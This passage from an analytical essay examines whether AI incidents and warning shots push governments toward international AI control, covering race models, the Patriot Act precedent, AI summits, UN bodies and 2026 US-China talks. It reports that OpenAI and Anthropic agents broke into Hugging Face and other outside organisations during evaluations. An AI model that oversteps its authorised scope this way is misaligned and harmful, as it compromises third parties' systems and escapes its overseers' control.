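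Suppose that a crisis has a 70 per cent chance of meeting each of four conditions: being large enough to matter, clear enough to attribute, harmful enough to both great powers, and small enough to recover from. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all four is only about 24 per cent. Better investigation might raise the chance of clear attribution to 90 per cent, but the combined chance would still be only about 31 per cent. Good preparation can improve the odds, but it has much less influence on how large the crisis is or whom it hurts.

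### Could a warning shot speed up the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of an AI race to argue that a warning shot would change little by itself. A disaster would hurt every competitor no matter which one caused it, so learning that it would be more severe makes winning and losing look worse by the same amount.

For example, suppose the first of two states to build a very powerful AI system gains 10 units if the system is safe. Whichever state builds it, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each state loses 30. A state then expects to gain 2 if it builds first and to lose 6 if its rival does, so building first is better by 8. Now suppose that, after a warning shot, both states believe they would each lose 100 in a disaster. Each expects to lose 12 if it builds first and 20 if its rival does, so building first is still better by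 8.

The pressure to race increases if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If a state puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent for its own system and 20 per cent for its rival's, the warning shot raises the advantage of building first from 12 to 19.

These comparisons assume that one of the states will build the system. If each could be sure that the other had stopped, both would gain from stopping and lose nothing. In the original example, a state that secretly continued would expect to gain 2 before the warning shot but lose 12 after it. The warning shot could therefore make a joint halt stable, if both sides could verify the halt. This is a strong reason to develop verification methods before a crisis, since governments would have little time to invent them during one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also allows for exceptions, such as a shock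 severe enough to make governments impose liability on developers.

### The law that was ready in 2001

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm argues that proposals written before a crisis determine almost all of the law that follows. The 2008 bank rescue drew on a short proposal the US Treasury had prepared months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on recommendations a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack of US government systems became public in 2020.

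The most troubling of gabsherm's examples is the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance in the United States. The Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1, and President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The government could move so fast because it already had proposals that had lacked political support, including some similar to wiretapping powers that Congress had left out of a 1996 anti-terrorism law.

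One section of the Patriot Act let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the government relied on it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans, which the public learned only through a leak in 2013. In 2014 an official oversight board reported that it could not find any case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

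The Patriot Act did some good by making it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, which they had failed to do before the attacks. But it shows that a proposal prepared before a crisis may not be the right response to it. After a shock, legislators have little time to ask whether a power drafted earlier would have prevented the disaster.

An AI crisis would give the same opportunity to anyone with a draft ready. Security agencies might ask for more surveillance, and large companies might offer rules that keep out smaller rivals. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States and thinks the industry is already much better positioned than its critics. This is a reason for critics to prepare too, and for publishing drafts early, while opponents still have time to find faults in them.

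Expiry dates are a weaker protection than they seem. Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An emergency power over AI could also become permanent once agencies relied on it. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts to limit the powers they propose, and they want strict transparency rules. These protections would probably work better if legislators wrote them into law before a crisis, when it is politically easier to refuse an agency's request.

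### Is preparation a different strategy?

Much of what Wilkinson and colleagues recommend is pre-emptive governance on a small scale. A government builds rules and institutions before harm occurs when it gives an institute a crisis mandate, requires companies to report incidents and agrees on triggers with its allies. Chesterman and Hall's proposed agency would start with similar work on testing and incident reports. They disagree with Wilkinson and colleagues mainly about when states will accept binding limits.

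A draft treaty would not avoid that disagreement, because negotiators can finish only the parts on which states already agree. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to settle the main duties in advance, and in general terms how to enforce them. They would leave until later the harder questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty, which divide rivals most. The Pandemic Agreement, which still lacks its annex, shows the risk of putting them off.

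An unfinished draft would still be useful, because it would show diplomats exactly what was in dispute, and a crisis might make them more willing to compromise. But if the section on inspection is still blank when the crisis comes, officials will probably adopt the treaty without any provision for inspection.

### Does expecting a crisis make one more likely?

Preparing for a crisis could weaken the effort to prevent one. A government might decide that prevention is hopeless, or put off a difficult agreement in the hope of better terms later. Wilkinson and colleagues say clearly that they do not want a crisis, but politicians could still use their argument to justify delay.

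Some preparation helps both to prevent a crisis and to respond to one. Zhang and colleagues compare the choice to fire safety, where building codes prevent fires and fire escapes help people survive them, and they are more interested in prevention. They want developers to commit in advance to adopting specific safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A company that follows such a policy may prevent an emergency, and its test results would also help officials if one happened anyway.

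The harm from complacency would depend on whether people could recover from the crisis. If preparation halved the damage from a recoverable crisis, complacency would have to double the chance of one to cancel the benefit. If nobody could recover, response plans would not reduce the damage, so no benefit would offset any increase in the chance of a crisis. Preparing for the aftermath is therefore a reasonable policy for cyberattacks and financial shocks, but a poor substitute for keeping control of a superintelligent system.

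Governments that wait may also find they can no longer act. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) identifies three likely ways for them to lose the ability to restrain AI: the spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. He thinks it may be impossible to tell when they will lose this ability, and recommends taking steps now that cost relatively little and preserve it. Tracking advanced chips could be one such step, since governments could not easily recreate the records during a crisis.

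## Have AI warnings and incidents brought international control closer?

By early December 2026, AI systems had broken into the computers of several organisations, and still no international body could inspect or restrict the most advanced models. But governments had done more than when there were only warnings. The United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and both presidents were talking publicly about safeguards. How much of this we can credit to the incidents depends partly on what governments were already doing.

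### Three years of warnings

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to keep meeting but accepted no limits. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes.

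This interest in catastrophic risk did not last. France called the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The US vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June.

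The British institute kept testing models after its name changed, so the new names do not prove that priorities changed. A new president had also taken office in Washington, which may have influenced the summits. Still, the summits shifted their focus from catastrophic harm to economic opportunity after only 15 months without a disaster.

The United Nations moved more slowly but continued its work. Its advisory body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. The report found that seven countries had joined all seven of the international AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 had joined none. It recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It did not recommend an agency, but it said that states might need an institution with powers to verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and concentrated.

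The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Neither deals with military uses, and the panel's 40 scientists can summarise evidence but cannot tell governments what to do. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against them. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

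States also agreed on one binding treaty in these years, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy. It lets members exempt national security and has no inspectors, so it is weak compared with an institution that can inspect members and enforce its rules.

### The incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

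On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Other breaches involved models from Meta and Google, and a case in Australia involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

The known harm in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases was unauthorised access to other people's computers, which is much less than the harm Chernobyl or even WannaCry caused. The incidents worried people mainly because of what they suggested about more capable systems, which makes them possible warning shots.

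### What the companies did

Companies responded first. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and in September, after further incidents, announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* also urged a slower pace.

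On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council. A briefing imposes no obligations on states.

The executives went further on 30 November. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks. He asked Congress to let the government halt models that become too powerful to contain easily, and to bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued the same day for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

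Amodei said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would lose nearly half its lead by delaying six weeks. This collective action problem explains why a company might slow down for a few weeks but want a law that makes its competitors slow down too.

Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argues that American companies had another motive, which was to protect their market dominance. The Chinese state newspaper pointed out in September that the same companies were adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic did go public in November, in the largest offering in history. The newspaper has its own reasons to distrust American companies, but the facts it cites are a fair reason not to treat voluntary pauses, which companies can end whenever they choose, as control.

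### From "fear-mongering" to "joint guardrails"

In mid-September neither Washington nor Beijing wanted an AI slowdown. On the 14th President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American debate "fear-mongering", as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports.

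Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments nevertheless discussed AI that month, during a round of trade talks in the United States. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the session. This was the first AI dialogue held under the trade talks, but officials from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, two years before any of the incidents.

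On 25 September, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which use different names for the technology but agree on the substance. The Americans said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese said it would take place in November.

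Bessent described more ambitious aims on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

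Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change for Trump, but notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

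Bessent added that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

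In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing. They reached that agreement without an incident like the Hugging Face breach. The 2026 understanding covers more decisions but is vaguer.

Trump's new position is also narrower than it may sound. At the Shenzhen summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which rules out an international agency with inspectors but not an agreement between two presidents.

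### Did the November exchange take place?

UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. No public report seems to confirm that it happened, and Bessent and He do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen either. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

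The silence is noticeable because the two governments held their first talks on farm trade on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry described them the next day (News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026)). Governments might well be more secretive about AI than about farm trade, though. If you had thought the AI meeting was 80 per cent likely to go ahead, and that if it did, there was a 70 per cent chance of a public announcement by now, hearing nothing should lower your estimate to about 55 per cent. It would be wrong to report that the meeting didn't happen or to count it as a success.

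Even if the meeting took place, it would give other countries and the public little assurance, because they know nothing about it. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article published three days before the meeting's reported date, suggested a more concrete subject for the talks, namely what developers must do before they release a system.

### What governments have built so far

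On 29 September Trump also signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

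The accord is more specific than anything the United States and China have announced, and external auditors could find problems that a company would prefer to ignore. But each company hires its own auditor, and the government has no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

| Response | National or international | Binding | Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Bletchley Declaration, 2023** | International | No | No |
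| **AI safety institutes, from 2023** | National, with an international network | No | They test models, mostly by agreement with companies |
| **Council of Europe convention, 2024** | International | Yes, for states that ratify | States report on themselves |
| **UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025–26** | International | No | No |
| **Security Council briefing, September 2026** | International | No | No |
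| **Call by 22 leaders for an AI institution, September 2026** | International | No | Proposes verification |
| **US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026** | Two states | No known binding terms | No known arrangements |
| **White House accord, September 2026** | National | No | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| **US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026** | National | Yes | The US government enforces it |
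| **US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026** | Two states | No written text | No |

None of the international responses combines inspection with enforcement. The only binding measure in the table that came after the Hugging Face breach is the American chip rule, which is meant to restrict access to computing power, not to make American AI systems safer. The US Commerce Department issued it three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry objected that the restrictions broke understandings between the two presidents.

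That rule could legally cut Chinese companies off from much of the computing power they rent abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting data centres abroad by the end of 2027. The promises American companies have made about their own models, by contrast, are voluntary.

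### Did the incidents work as focusing events?

The Hugging Face breach has most of the features in Birkland's definition. It was sudden, did some harm and revealed that worse might come, and hit an identifiable victim. But policymakers and the public learned the details in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible, and the independent investigation came out only on 26 August. The Anthropic breaches fit less well, because the public learned of the earliest one about three months after it happened.

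Attention to AI risk rose. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. By the end of November, according to *‘Beyond our control’*, Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made Congress more likely to pass safety legislation.

It is harder to say how much of this came from the incidents. In September a former Anthropic researcher drew enormous attention by claiming that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Voters were angry about data centres, and criticism over growing technology outages led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. These pressures overlapped within a few months, and some would probably have pushed AI up the agenda without any break-in. The warnings of 2023 had already brought the United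 States and China to the same summit.

States adopted two conventions within five months of Chernobyl. The same interval after the Hugging Face breach ends in mid-December 2026, and states have no comparable AI treaty ready to adopt. The incident channel has much the same purpose as the convention on early notification, but the United States and China have not even agreed publicly on what counts as an AI incident.

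At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, recommended that the two countries start by aligning their definitions of AI accidents and deciding which ones each must report. He also wanted to require companies to report incidents, but he opposed letting powerful figures with vested interests decide how fast AI develops.

The incidents seem to have worked as focusing events only in that they drew political attention and helped to start some talks. They haven't yet made powerful states accept anything they had refused before.

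### Rivalry or compulsion?

Sears argued that great powers fail to control a dangerous technology when they see it mainly as part of their rivalry. His three variables mostly point towards failure with AI as well.

The distribution of power is unstable because the United States leads in AI and fears losing its lead. Bessent has said that companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China is important. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would give up the American advantage. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argue that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. The Soviet Union responded to the Baruch Plan with similar suspicion.

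Domestic groups have competing aims. Unlike the scientists who campaigned in 1946, who did not own the bomb, the executives who now ask for limits sell the technology. In one essay, Amodei called for a power to halt AI models and supported three bills to tighten export controls on advanced technology such as AI chips. He may see these proposals as consistent, because slowing down is less risky for an American company if China is further behind. But a Chinese official could reasonably see them as a single plan to keep China second. In Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered the American calls for a slowdown with "Development is paramount".

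The leaders' stated views have changed. In September Trump resisted new curbs while Xi asked for safeguards (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). By late November both spoke of shared safeguards, although Trump still described the technology as "almost completely good". This is the best evidence that danger compels cooperation. But Trump changed his language shortly after his party lost the midterm elections, so he may have been responding to worried voters more than to the danger. Danger would still be influencing the government in that case, but its influence would depend on voters staying worried.

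Rivalry explains the responses better than compulsion does. The two governments agreed to measures that demanded little of them, such as talking, reporting incidents and keeping humans involved in military decisions. When a measure imposed a serious burden, it fell on the rival. If fear of AI itself were now the main influence on policy, we would expect at least one of them to offer to limit its own most advanced systems if the other did the same.

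Rivalry does not explain everything. A strict version of Sears's theory does not easily explain two rivals agreeing to an incident channel at all, though Washington and Moscow agreed to a similar channel, the hotline, in 1963. Lock-in may also be part of the explanation. Trump is still promoting new data centres, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who could lose money if a government stopped its models.

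These months don't refute the stronger form of the compulsion thesis either. Its supporters can say that a break-in at one company is far too small to compel anything, and that Kant expected weak attempts at union first. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because weak agreements then count as a first step rather than a failure. A more harmful incident while relations between Washington and Beijing were getting worse would distinguish the two accounts, since compulsion predicts stronger joint rules and rivalry predicts more blame and more export controls.

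The harm so far has also been uneven. The models in the best-documented breaches were American, which gives Beijing a reason to see the incidents as a failure of American companies. Wilkinson and colleagues expect comprehensive rules only after a crisis that hurts the major powers about equally, so even people who believe that crises lead to governance should not have expected much from these incidents.

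### What is too recent to judge

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026)). They could publish the terms of their guardrails there, or they could spend the meeting on chips and minerals, since their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The incident channel may already be working in private, but it would be more credible if the two governments named the officials who answer it and the kinds of incident they must report.

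The White House accord's first deadline is 31 December. A company that hires an auditor by then will have kept one promise, but we will learn more from whether the auditor can publish an unwelcome finding. In Congress, the export controls are closer to becoming law than the safety proposals, because legislators are negotiating to add the controls to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. The power to halt a dangerous model is still a proposal.

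The UN's Global Dialogue next meets in New York in 2027. China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)), but it has not publicly said it would let UN inspectors into a Chinese data centre.
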